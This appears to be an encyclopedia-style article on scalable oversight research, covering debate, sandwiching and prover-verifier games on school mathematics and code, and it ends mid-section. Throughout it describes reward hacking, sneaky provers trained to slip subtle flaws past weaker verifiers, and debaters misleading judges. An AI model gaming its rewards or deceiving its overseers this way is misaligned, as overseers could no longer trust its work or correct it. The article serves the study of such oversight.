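# Code and Mathematics as Testbeds for Overseeing AI Agents

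## Why oversight is tested on code and mathematics

Scalable oversight is an area of AI safety research that studies how a person or AI model can judge the work of a more capable AI. Developers depend on such judgements in training, where feedback on a model's outputs shapes what it learns to do, and in use, where someone has to decide whether to accept its output. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), written mostly at the AI company Anthropic, described the aim as supervision that stays reliable after models reach roughly human-level performance.

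Julian Michael, who worked on one of the debate experiments described below, gave an example of the difficulty in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. If an AI writes a long report on public policy or on a scientific experiment, a reader who does not understand the science cannot tell whether the report is correct, and so cannot give feedback that would improve the next one. The feedback may even do harm. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if human raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training on their ratings teaches a model to sound truthful.

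To test an oversight method, experimenters must know which outputs are correct so that they can score the supervisor's verdicts, but the supervisor must not know, or the test would not show whether the method helps. The *ground truth* is whether an output is correct, and the *oracle* is whatever supplies it, such as an answer key or a set of hidden tests for a program. The tasks for which people most want oversight have no oracle, so experimenters use substitute tasks, called *testbeds*, that have one, and hide it from the supervisor.

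### Experiments with questions and answers

Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a design called *sandwiching*. The experimenter picks a task that a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get expert-quality work out of the model without help from the experts, who only grade the result at the end. For instance, people without clinical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model without consulting a clinician or a medical text. Cotra had in mind *fuzzy tasks*, such as health advice, that no program can score adequately, unlike Go, where every game can be scored as a win or a loss.

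Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in which answer keys replaced the experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chat assistant that often made mistakes. Some were exam questions from MMLU. Others came from QuALITY and were about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes to answer these, which was too little time to read the story. On MMLU, people alone got 57% right, the model at its best got 66%, and people with the model got 75%. The figures for QuALITY were 49%, 67% and 77%. Published estimates for experts were 90% or higher on both. Although the model helped, participants sometimes accepted false claims that it stated confidently. They also saw the correct answer after each question, which would not be possible for people supervising a model more capable than themselves.

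A more elaborate method is *debate*, first proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two AIs argue before a human judge over "a question or proposed action". The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The early experiments with language covered only questions.

Michael and colleagues also used QuALITY, but hid the story from the judge entirely. In each debate, two people who had read the story argued for opposite answers, and they could show the judge short quotations that the software verified as genuine. Most of the debaters were competitive debaters from New York University. The experimenters compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears only one side, and they had the consultant argue for the wrong answer half of the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The difference disappeared when GPT-4 replaced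 the human debaters and consultants.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, then got debate to work with AI debaters. Human judges were 88% accurate with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Language-model judges were 76%, 54% and 48% accurate. Judges were more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants.

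In all these debates, however, the judge was weaker only in the sense that it had not read the story, and a judge who can read it needs much less help. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of two-choice questions, and in most of these the judge saw everything that the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time. Debate clearly beat a judge answering alone only where the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, and even there, giving the judge the article worked better. On the text questions with nothing hidden, which included some mathematics and coding, debate gave one judge a small gain and another no significant gain. A third judge, which was as strong as the debaters,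 became less accurate with debate.

Part of the earlier success may therefore have come from debaters giving the judge quotations the judge did not have. A person supervising a very capable AI will often have all the material but lack the skill to check it. To study that situation, experimenters need tasks that are hard to check even when the judge can see everything.

### From a question to a working system

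Four features of a task matter a good deal to a supervisor: whether the AI chooses its answer from a list or produces its own, how many steps the work takes, whether an oracle exists, and whether anyone can undo what the AI has done. A shop's refunds are one example. A customer buys two shirts at £40 each, uses a £20 voucher and then returns one. The pair cost £60 after the voucher, so the refund should be £30.

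| | Multiple-choice question | Program or derivation | Agent's work on live systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Chosen | Produced | Produced, together with actions |
| Steps | Few | Several to very many | Often very many |
| Oracle | Answer key | Hidden tests, answer key or proof checker | Often none |
| Undoing it | Nothing to undo | Discard the draft | Sometimes impossible |
| The refund | Does this function return £30 or £40? | Write the function | Put it into service and pay customers |

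In the multiple-choice version, the AI reads a finished refund function and says whether it returns £30 or £40 for a particular order. A judge who guesses will be right half the time, and whoever wrote the question has already decided what the wrong answer is.

When a model writes a function to calculate refunds, the function has to handle vouchers, delivery fees, rounding, and a customer who returns one of two shirts today and the other next week. It might handle the first return correctly and overpay on the second, and a summary of the code would not reveal the error. The mistakes are the model's own, but the experimenter can still find them by running the function on orders whose correct refunds are already known. A mathematical derivation also takes many steps, but the experimenter can check the final number against an answer key, or check a formal proof with a proof checker, a program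 that verifies each logical step.

Programs also come in every size, so experimenters can vary how much the supervisor has to review. The coding tasks in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) range from a data-format parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. No developer can sensibly read all the code in the largest programs, so oversight depends on automated tests.

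Now suppose an *agent*, an AI that carries out tasks by acting through software tools, puts the refund function into service. It connects the function to the payment system, pays the waiting refunds and emails the customers. Even if the function passes every hidden test, the agent could still pay everyone twice. To catch this, a supervisor has to go through the *trajectory*, the full record of the agent's steps, tool calls and results. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) warns that the volume and complexity of this activity can exceed what users can follow. No test suite lists everything the agent should have left alone. The emails cannot be unsent, and the shop may not get its money back. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly notes that training methods that grade each step do well in mathematics, where the steps have checkable answers, but that open-ended agent work often has no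 such answers.

Code and mathematics are thus a compromise. The AI does extended work of its own, the judge can see all of it but may still be unable to check it, and the experimenter can score the outcome easily. The research group Arcadia Alignment also argued for starting with checkable tasks in *debate with self play best of n optimization*, because if training by debate does not help on them, it almost certainly will not help on fuzzy ones. Success on checkable tasks, however, would not show that the results transfer to fuzzy tasks. Scoring is also imperfect, since an answer key for the final number will pass a solution that reached it by bad reasoning, and some keys and tests are wrong.

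### Training on a verdict

Experiments on overseeing work that a model produces usually have a *proposer*, the model that writes the solution, and a *judge*, a weaker model or a person who decides whether to accept it. Many add a *critic*, which looks for faults in the solution. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lets the critic choose whether to agree with the proposer, and compares this with *open consultancy*, in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. Open consultancy is a fairer comparison than the older form of consultancy, because no model has to defend an answer it would not have given. Other researchers work on the proposer instead, as in the prover-verifier game, which trains it to write solutions that a weak checker can follow.

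The judge's verdict matters most when it is used to train the proposer. In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The reward can come from an oracle, such as a set of tests that a program either passes or fails. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Where no oracle exists, the reward has to come from a judge. If the judge is an AI, the method is usually called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. With any judge, a wrong solution that convinces it receives the same reward as a correct one.

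This allows *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score by exploiting faults in the scoring instead of doing the task. The US standards agency NIST describes it as a model settling on unintended solutions that bring a high reward. It can happen because most scores measure a stand-in for the real goal. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the example of passing tests as a stand-in for working code. A refund program that recognises the orders in the tests and prints the expected amounts would get a perfect score but be useless to the shop. An oracle that supplies the reward can therefore be hacked too if its tests cover too few cases.

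Reward hacking is hard to see on a fuzzy task, because a rising reward looks like progress. On a checkable task, experimenters can train on one measure and hold back another to check the results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) did this with mathematics problems. In its main experiments, the proposer learned from the verdicts of a weaker judge, and the answer key was used only for measurement. If the judge's approval rises while accuracy against the key falls, the proposer is learning to win the judge's approval rather than solve the problems. The experimenters kept the key out of training to imitate real tasks that have no key, since anyone who had one would simply train on it.

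Zhao and colleagues applied the same idea to tests. They showed agents tests of single features of a program and hid tests that combined those features as a real user would. An agent that passes all of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 40 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues read such a gap as reward hacking, but some of it could equally be incompetence, since an agent that isn't gaming the tests can still write a program whose parts fail to work together.

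### Counting a judge's mistakes

A judge can err by accepting a wrong solution, a *false acceptance*, or by rejecting a right one, a *false rejection*. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, doesn't distinguish between these errors, so it can make a useless judge look good. If 80 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that accepts every solution is 80% accurate even though it detects none of the 20 wrong ones.

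| Judge | Wrong solutions accepted | Right solutions rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 80% |
| Rejects everything | 0 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 20% |
| Checks the work | 5 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 79% |

The judge that accepts everything has the highest accuracy, although its verdicts carry no information. If the proposer improves until 90 solutions in 100 are right, that judge's accuracy rises to 90% even though the judge hasn't changed. Counting only the wrong solutions caught is no better, because the judge that rejects everything then gets a perfect score. For this reason, *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a study of reviewers of AI-written code, reported both the share of defective work rejected and the share of acceptable work rejected.

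Other experimenters combine both errors into a single number. Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on right and wrong solutions and averages the two scores, so that the rarer class counts as much as the common one. In the example, the judge that accepts everything scores 0.44 and the one that checks the work scores 0.72. In their 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely verdicts match the truth. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0. The judge that checks the work scores about 0.48, and the one that accepts everything scores 0 by convention. Kenton and colleagues used a fall in this coefficient during training as their working definition of reward hacking.

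Elasky and colleagues argue that a false acceptance does more harm in training than a false rejection, because it teaches the proposer that flawed work is acceptable, while a false rejection only withholds a reward it had earned. That seems right when false rejections are roughly random. But a judge that regularly rejected one sound but unfamiliar method would presumably teach the proposer to stop using it.

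## The prover-verifier game on school mathematics

How well a judge can assess a solution depends partly on how the proposer writes it. The prover-verifier game trains the proposer to write legibly. *Legibility* is how easily a less capable checker can tell whether a solution is right. In this game, the proposer is called the *prover* and the judge the *verifier*, and both learn during the game.

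### The original game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) took its idea from complexity theory, which studies what a limited but trustworthy verifier can learn from a powerful prover that may lie. In the paper's game, the verifier was rewarded for answering yes-or-no questions correctly, while the prover was rewarded whenever the verifier answered yes, whether or not that was true. The prover therefore helps the verifier when the true answer is yes and tries to deceive it when the true answer is no.

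In a good outcome, the verifier is both *complete* and *sound*. It is complete if some prover can always convince it that the answer is yes when the correct answer is yes, so a failure of completeness is a false rejection. It is sound if no prover can convince it that the answer is yes when the correct answer is no, so a failure of soundness is a false acceptance. Soundness is a much stronger property than a low rate of false acceptances in an experiment, because it covers every possible prover, including ones that nobody has trained yet.

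Whether the game produces such a verifier depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information, because the verifier would use any information about the truth to answer "no" more often. If the verifier instead sees the question before choosing a strategy, it can choose to always give that question's answer, and it never learns to check anything. The game works when the verifier commits to a way of checking before it knows the question and the prover then finds its best reply. Game theorists call this a *Stackelberg game* and its stable outcomes *Stackelberg equilibria*. Anil and colleagues proved that in this order, an outcome is an equilibrium exactly when the checking is complete and sound, provided that a complete and sound way of checking exists.

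They then had small neural networks play the game. In one task, the prover saw a 10-by-10 grid containing a plus sign in one of two colours. The verifier had to name the colour but could look at only part of the grid, so it relied on the prover to tell it where to look. If the plus had the colour the prover was arguing for, the prover learned to send its location. If not, it sent the location of whatever looked most like one, and the verifier learned to look there and answer no. To test soundness, the experimenters froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. All of the verifier's yes answers remained correct, and 99% were correct when the experimenters optimised the messages directly. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected none of the false claims in these tests.

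### From yes and no to written solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the game to school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. OpenAI's short summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), includes one of the problems: Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. How old is the father? The answer is 45.

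Here the prover writes a full solution and the verifier scores it. The prover should write solutions that the verifier accepts, correct ones in its *helpful* role and wrong ones in its *sneaky* role. Completeness now means that the helpful prover always solves the problem and the verifier always accepts the solution. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution from any prover of the same model family. Kirchner and colleagues aimed only for approximate versions of both, since neural networks are never perfect.

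Write x for a problem and z for a solution. Let c(x, z) be 1 if the final answer in z matches the answer key and 0 if it does not, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, between 0 and 1. Call the helpful prover's solution h and the sneaky prover's solution s. The verifier tries to maximise

Rᵥ = −½ E ℓ(v(x, h), c(x, h)) − ½ E ℓ(v(x, s), c(x, s))

where E means the average over problems and ℓ is a penalty that is zero only when the score equals the truth. Helpful and sneaky solutions thus count equally. The prover tries to maximise

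Rₚ = ½ E r(v(x, h), c(x, h)) + ½ E r(v(x, s), 1 − c(x, s))

The second entry in r is 1 when the solution suits the role, meaning a correct solution from the helpful prover or a wrong one from the sneaky prover. The reward r must be higher for any solution that suits the role than for any that does not, and among solutions that suit the role, it must be higher for more convincing ones.

According to the theorem, when the verifier moves first, the strategies form a Stackelberg equilibrium if and only if completeness and soundness hold. The core of the argument is that if the verifier gave some wrong solution a score above zero, the sneaky prover would get a higher reward by switching to it, and the verifier would incur an avoidable penalty. At equilibrium, therefore, the verifier gives no wrong solution a score above zero.

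This argument needs a sneaky prover that will find any weakness in the verifier, and the theorem supplies one by assuming that provers can be any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions. Real language models choose their words partly at random and can represent only some mappings, and training finds only some of those. A real sneaky prover may therefore stop finding new ways to fool the verifier while the verifier still has many weaknesses. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not match the assumption about provers. The proof also assumes that the verifier can reduce its penalty to zero, which may be impossible for a model much weaker than the prover.

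### One round of training

The experimenters added 100,000 synthetic problems to a standard set of school math problems and split the combined set in half, so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same problem.

1. The experimenters collect solutions to the verifier's problems, half of them correct and half wrong. In the first round these come from the untrained prover, and the wrong ones are its ordinary mistakes.
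2. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong solutions to the same problem.
3. The prover practises on its own half of the problems. A prompt assigns it one of the two roles at random. The sneaky prompt asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and warns that an obvious flaw will bring negative feedback.
4. The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as well as the helpful prover's correct ones.
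5. The new solutions join the pool from which the next verifier will learn. Both models go back to their original weights, so only the pool carries over.

The helpful and sneaky provers are a single model with two prompts. In each new round, the verifier trains on the tricks that worked in the previous round, so the sneaky prover has to find new ones.

The reward in step 3 compares solutions within a batch. Suppose the prover writes four solutions to the problem about Shawna's father. The verifier's raw scores in training can be any number, and the invented scores below have an average of 1.0. The rule first subtracts this average from each score. A solution at or below average gets −1, whatever its answer. A solution above average gets its adjusted score if it suits the prover's role, and the negative of that score if it does not.

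| Solution | Answer | Score | Score minus average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear and correct | 45 | 3.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| B: makes Shawna 15 instead of 9 | 75 | 2.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| C: correct but rambling | 45 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| D: says that 5 × 9 = 36 | 36 | −2.0 | −3.0 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover learns to write more solutions like A, and the sneaky prover learns to write more like B. Solution C gets no credit for being correct because the verifier did not find it convincing. If B had scored only 0.3 above average, the helpful prover would have lost 0.3, less than it lost for the correct solution C. The rule therefore violates the theorem's first condition.

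Kirchner and colleagues broke it on purpose because a stricter rule, which gave a fixed penalty to every solution that did not suit its prover's role, worked less well. They suspect the stricter rule pushed the helpful and sneaky provers into different writing styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style without checking the mathematics. In support of this, a very small model could easily tell the two provers' solutions apart throughout training under the stricter rule, but could do little better than guess by the last round under the rule in the table.

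### What people could check in 45 seconds

To measure legibility, Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 paid workers whether solutions were correct. The workers had 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. The study collected 15,983 judgements on a balanced set of correct and incorrect solutions. The time limit made these supervisors weak, since most adults could solve the problems themselves with a few minutes and a pencil.

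One prover was trained only for correctness, with no verifier. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. The workers judged these solutions more slowly and less accurately than the untrained prover's, making nearly twice as many errors by OpenAI's account. Accuracy fell most on problems that the prover could not reliably solve, where a check would be most useful.

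The game largely prevented this. By the end, the workers could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could judge the untrained prover's, and the helpful prover solved many more problems. However, its accuracy improved only about half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracies at 60% with the game and 80% with correctness-only training. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the *legibility tax*. They also note that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but easier to read. That might provide some of the game's benefit without a verifier.

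The most surprising result is that writing solutions for a small model to check also helped people check them. The evidence is good for helpful solutions and weak for sneaky ones. The claim that people became worse at judging sneaky solutions as training went on comes from an earlier pilot, which Kirchner and colleagues warn may be flawed. It had only 10 workers, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue could explain the decline, but practice could not, because it should have made them better at judging the later rounds.

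There is other evidence that the sneaky prover became subtler. When GPT-4 rated small portions of its solutions, the average portion became more valid from round to round, while the worst portion stayed bad. The flaws were now confined to a single spot in otherwise sound work. On the problem about Shawna's father, an early sneaky solution claims that 5 times 9 is 36, which is easy to catch. A later one multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, then calculates correctly to reach 75. A reader has to check it against the problem to find the mistake.

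### How weak the verifier can be

The verifiers also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by training new sneaky provers solely to attack a finished verifier. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers whose initial training used about a hundredth as much computation as the prover's. When the verifier's initial training used a thousandth as much, two of the three kinds of attack still worked until the fifth round. Other attacks might have succeeded.

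Training went well with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. One prover trained with a verifier that small filled its solution with phrases about "useful concepts" and gave 385 dollars as the answer to the problem about Shawna's father. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, and the prover ended up accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work at all, while a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They add that they had not tuned the training for every size, so these limits may not be real.

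If the limits are real, they matter for oversight because people cannot choose how far a future model's abilities will exceed their own, the way an experimenter can pick a verifier of the right size. A chain of increasingly large verifiers might help, but the experiment did not test one.

### What happens without an answer key

The method relied on ground truth throughout. The answer key labelled the solutions that the verifier learned from, and it determined the sign of the prover's reward. In the table above, the helpful prover loses 1.5 for solution B only because the key marks it wrong. If the reward were the verifier's adjusted score, the prover would earn 1.5 for it instead.

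Kirchner and colleagues ran a version of this in which the prover had no assigned role and was rewarded only with the verifier's score. In each round, they trained the prover until it was right less than 20% of the time, then added its solutions to the verifier's pool and started again. The prover generally took longer to go wrong in later rounds, so the verifier was improving. The pilot found no significant improvement in how well people could judge the solutions, although its flaws affect this result as well. The verifier still learned from the answer key, and they left training without labels to future work.

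Suppose a developer wants legible work on a task without an oracle, such as a plan for moving the refund system from the previous section to a new payment company. The developer could train the prover and verifier on refund functions, where hidden tests supply the labels, and hope that both carry over to the plan. Kirchner and colleagues suggest this kind of transfer but did not test it, since they used only one set of problems. The verifier's robustness may not carry over, because it came from training in which the answer key identified the convincing but wrong solutions after every round, and the plans have no such key. Kirchner and colleagues also mention using agreement between several solutions in place of the key, but solutions from one model may all share the same mistake.

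### Separating the solution from the explanation

The legibility tax may matter more for models that write long reasoning before they answer, because developers train much of that reasoning for the correctness of the final answer. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave small models the first part of a larger model's reasoning and tested whether they could finish the problem. They used 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models, on mathematics, science and logic questions. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to be less useful to the small models, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th for usefulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking came third for accuracy and first for usefulness. The test used only reasoning that had led to a correct answer. Continuing correct reasoning is a different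 skill from spotting an error, although Roytburg and colleagues found that the first gave some indication of the second in mathematics and logic.

Sullivan and Koller (2026) argue in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that some loss is unavoidable. They define *language drift* as the distance between a model's output and what people would write. They prove that rewarding only the final answer puts no limit on drift, since the reasoning can change in any way that doesn't affect the answers. In one of their examples, a small model trained on school mathematics wrote about the cost of a dog when it meant the cost of grooming the dog. They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach.

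This second result is weaker than it may seem, because the measure of drift includes the answers. A model that kept writing plain English while growing ever more certain of the right answers would also drift without limit. Sullivan and Koller accept this, but reply that on problems people get wrong, the model would be pairing right answers with reasoning that leads people to wrong ones, so the reasoning would no longer mean the same thing. They do not show how much drift a given gain in accuracy requires, so the proof leaves open whether the tax on school mathematics must be 20 percentage points or almost nothing.

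Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models, a possible remedy that Kirchner and colleagues had proposed. They train a *solver* only for correctness, then freeze it. A *translator* rewrites the solver's solution so that a verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator is given the correct answer so that it can avoid it, and writes convincing solutions with wrong answers. Kim and Lee also changed the definition of completeness, which had required a prover to solve every problem. Their definition only requires the verifier to accept correct solutions, so a system can be legible and still make mistakes, as long as the verifier catches them.

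They used Llama-2-7b-chat as the solver and translator, and a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, as the verifier. The training set had 16,000 school problems. The results on 1,024 test problems were as follows:

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The design nearly guarantees that the tax appears to vanish, because the translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The translator did so 99.8% of the time, which shows that it could copy an answer. The comparison with the ordinary game is also uneven, because the translator could see the solver's work, while the ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing. Kim and Lee say that this lack of room could have been another main cause of the ordinary prover's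 low accuracy.

The important question is therefore whether the translations were easier to check, which Kim and Lee did not test on people. One of their samples gives reason for concern. In the problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds, the translator's solution says that 42 books went out yesterday and 126 today, then gives the answer as 168. The sneaky translator's solution has the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. The translator's text had become shorter and tidier, but it had lost the addition, the one step that separates the right answer from the wrong one.

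The translator may also give reasons that the solver never used. That is acceptable if the only aim is to check the answer, but it does not help someone who wants to know how the solver reached it. The method still needs an answer key to train the verifier and to specify what the sneaky translator should avoid. The key also identifies the solver's mistakes in training, so that the faithful translator loses reward when it makes a wrong answer convincing.

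### A verifier that asks questions about code

In the experiments so far, the verifier reads one piece of text and decides. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, let it question the prover over several turns. They showed that the theorem of Anil and colleagues depends on a verifier that never accepts a false claim. If the verifier is sometimes wrong, as any real one will be, there are games in which reaching an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliable checking. They proved that equilibria in their multi-turn protocol match reliable checking, at least approximately.

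A small experiment shows why it helps to let the verifier ask questions. The verifier had to decide whether two networks of points and lines have the same structure. It could pick a point in one network and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other, a test it could not use without asking questions.

Hammond and Adam-Day then moved to code. They took 4,877 programming problems, each with a correct human-written Python solution and another to which GPT-4o-mini had added a subtle bug. The buggy program had to remain valid Python but fail at least one test, and the typical bug changed only seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and argued that the verifier should accept the program, whether or not it had a bug. The verifier, GPT-4o-mini, had access to the whole program and the 50% prior probability of a bug. Both models trained for eight rounds by *expert iteration*, in which a model learns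 to imitate its own past conversations that earned a reward.

Verifiers that could question one prover, or two provers that couldn't communicate with each other, were around 11% more accurate than a verifier trained to judge alone. The experimenters also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases in which the verifier was wrong every time. Most protocols had fewer such cases than the lone verifier, and questioning two provers led to the fewest.

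Part of the 11% probably came from a fault in the lone verifier's training. The verifier started out rejecting too many programs. Expert iteration made this worse because it trains the verifier to imitate conversations that ended in a correct verdict, and when a verifier mostly rejects, most of its correct verdicts are rejections. To correct this, Hammond and Adam-Day replaced the verifier's verdict with the true one in 80% of the training conversations at first, then lowered that share to zero. The lone verifier became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the other protocols changed little.

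The experiment also differs from overseeing a model's own work, because the prover defended programs it had not written. A planted bug is a small change to a working program, whereas a model that misunderstands a problem may write a program that is wrong from the start. Planting bugs gives the experimenter reliable labels, but only where a correct program already exists.

Both this method and the sneaky role in the mathematics experiments train a strong model to mislead a weaker one. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that a model that learns to do this could also manipulate people. The concern applies directly to the school mathematics prover, whose helpful and sneaky roles share weights and differ only in their prompt.

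Hammond and Adam-Day tested debate on the same programs, with one prover arguing for acceptance and another for rejection. Under ordinary expert iteration, the debate verifier rejected too often, as the lone verifier did. They suggest that the provers have unequal tasks, because the one arguing for rejection needs to point to only one bug, while the other has to defend every line. With the corrected training, debate became more accurate, and the share of cases that its verifier always got wrong fell sharply.

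## Debates about code before people and weaker models

Hammond and Adam-Day trained their debaters and verifiers for the task. Other researchers tested debates about code without such training, using first people who could not program and later weaker language models as judges.

### Judges who cannot program

In 2024, researchers at New York University wanted to test debate with judges who could see everything but lacked the skill to check it. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots, after which they dropped the project in that form. The judges were five people with no programming experience who had already worked on the debate experiments of Khan and colleagues. For each question, they saw a short Python function, an input and two possible outputs, the correct one and one invented by GPT-4.

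Either two copies of a model debated the outputs, or a single consultant argued for one output, picked at random. The judges could question the models and search the web. In each pilot, every judge took part in two debates and two consultancies, which gave ten verdicts per protocol, all on the same four questions.

The first pilot used GPT-4 Turbo and easy functions from HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. One of the functions takes a number x and a base. As long as x is above zero, it divides x by the base, writes the remainder in front of the digits it already has, and then subtracts the base from x. For x = 8 and a base of 3, it runs as follows:

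| x | Remainder after dividing by 3 | Digits so far | x after subtracting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 22 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 222 | −1 |

The function therefore returns 222. The wrong option was 22, which is 8 in base 3. A function that converted numbers to base 3 would divide x by 3 at each step, but this one subtracts 3. A judge who misses the difference may well find an argument for 22 convincing. Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates were on this question.

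| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| First pilot: easy functions, GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 10 right | 10 of 10 right |
| Second pilot: harder functions, Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 right | 9 of 10 right |

With ten verdicts each, a difference of one or two means little. The researchers were more troubled by how well the judges did in consultancy. They had included it partly to check that the models could exploit the judges' ignorance. If a consultant could argue equally well for either output, a judge who knew nothing about programming would be right about half the time, but these judges were right 19 times out of 20. In the second pilot, they gave the right answer an average probability of 88% when the consultant argued against it, and only 66% when the consultant argued for it.

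The models were bad at defending wrong answers. For example, one function counts the sentences that begin with the word "I", so it returns 0 for the input "Hello world". The consultant that had to defend the answer 1 claimed that the input met the condition through an "abstract logic" in the function, and the judge took this vagueness as a sign that the consultant had no evidence. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if its prompt hinted at misleading anyone. After the researchers removed those hints, it still often refused or changed sides on easy functions. It was more cooperative on harder functions from the APPS dataset, but the model defending the right answer also made more mistakes on those. The researchers also gave the models a step-by-step record of the program's run, which another copy of Claude had altered to support the wrong answer. This helped only a little, and one consultant claimed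 that 14 is less than 5.

The researchers concluded that the setting was invalid and that the result did not count against debate. That seems right, but for the same reason the pilots are not evidence for debate either. The judges relied on contradictions and evasions that a more capable liar would avoid. One judge believed a consultant because it kept giving the same evidence whatever the judge asked. The judges also made little use of the web search, which would matter more against a debater that could invent a consistent but false account of how Python works. The researchers thought a valid test would need models, perhaps specially trained, that can mislead a judge over a whole conversation, but they did not have any.

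### Weaker language models as judges

With models as judges, experimenters can run hundreds of debates and let the proposer write its own program. Elasky and Nakasako did this in experiments published in February 2026, with mostly negative results. Debate led to less accurate verdicts than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons and to more accurate verdicts in only one. Judges were usually at least as accurate when they saw the solutions without any arguments. The worst results came from debates in which two copies of GPT-5-mini each wrote a program and defended it. The judge, GPT-5-nano, endorsed 90% of the wrong programs, compared with 39% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako suggested that when a judge sees two confident debaters answer each other's objections, it concludes that one of them must be right. They later attributed the higher rate after debate to faulty tests and instructions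 in the dataset.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) reported better results a few months later in *When does debate help a weak judge?* The post accompanies their preprint, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, and they revised it in June 2026 to add mathematics. Their experiments used one proposer and one critic, both copies of the same strong model. The critic read the proposer's solution and stated whether it agreed. The judge, a weaker model from the same developer, then had to decide whether the solution was correct. It saw the whole problem and solution but could not run code.

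The coding tasks were 976 problems from CodeContests+, a collection of programming competition problems with improved tests. The logic tasks were the 120 puzzles in the evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. An answer counts only if every cell is right. Elasky and colleagues compared four protocols:

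| Protocol | What the judge sees besides the problem |
|---|---|
| Answer alone | The solution |
| Open consultancy | The solution and the proposer's speeches in its defence |
| Single critique | The solution and the critic's stance with its reasons |
| Full debate | The solution, the critique and two rounds of speeches from both sides |

In each round of debate, the proposer and critic spoke at the same time, so neither could see the other's speech until the next round.

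### Macro-F1 and the main result

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, the average of one score for rejections and one for acceptances. For rejections, the score is

F1 = 2 × correct rejections ÷ (all rejections + all wrong solutions)

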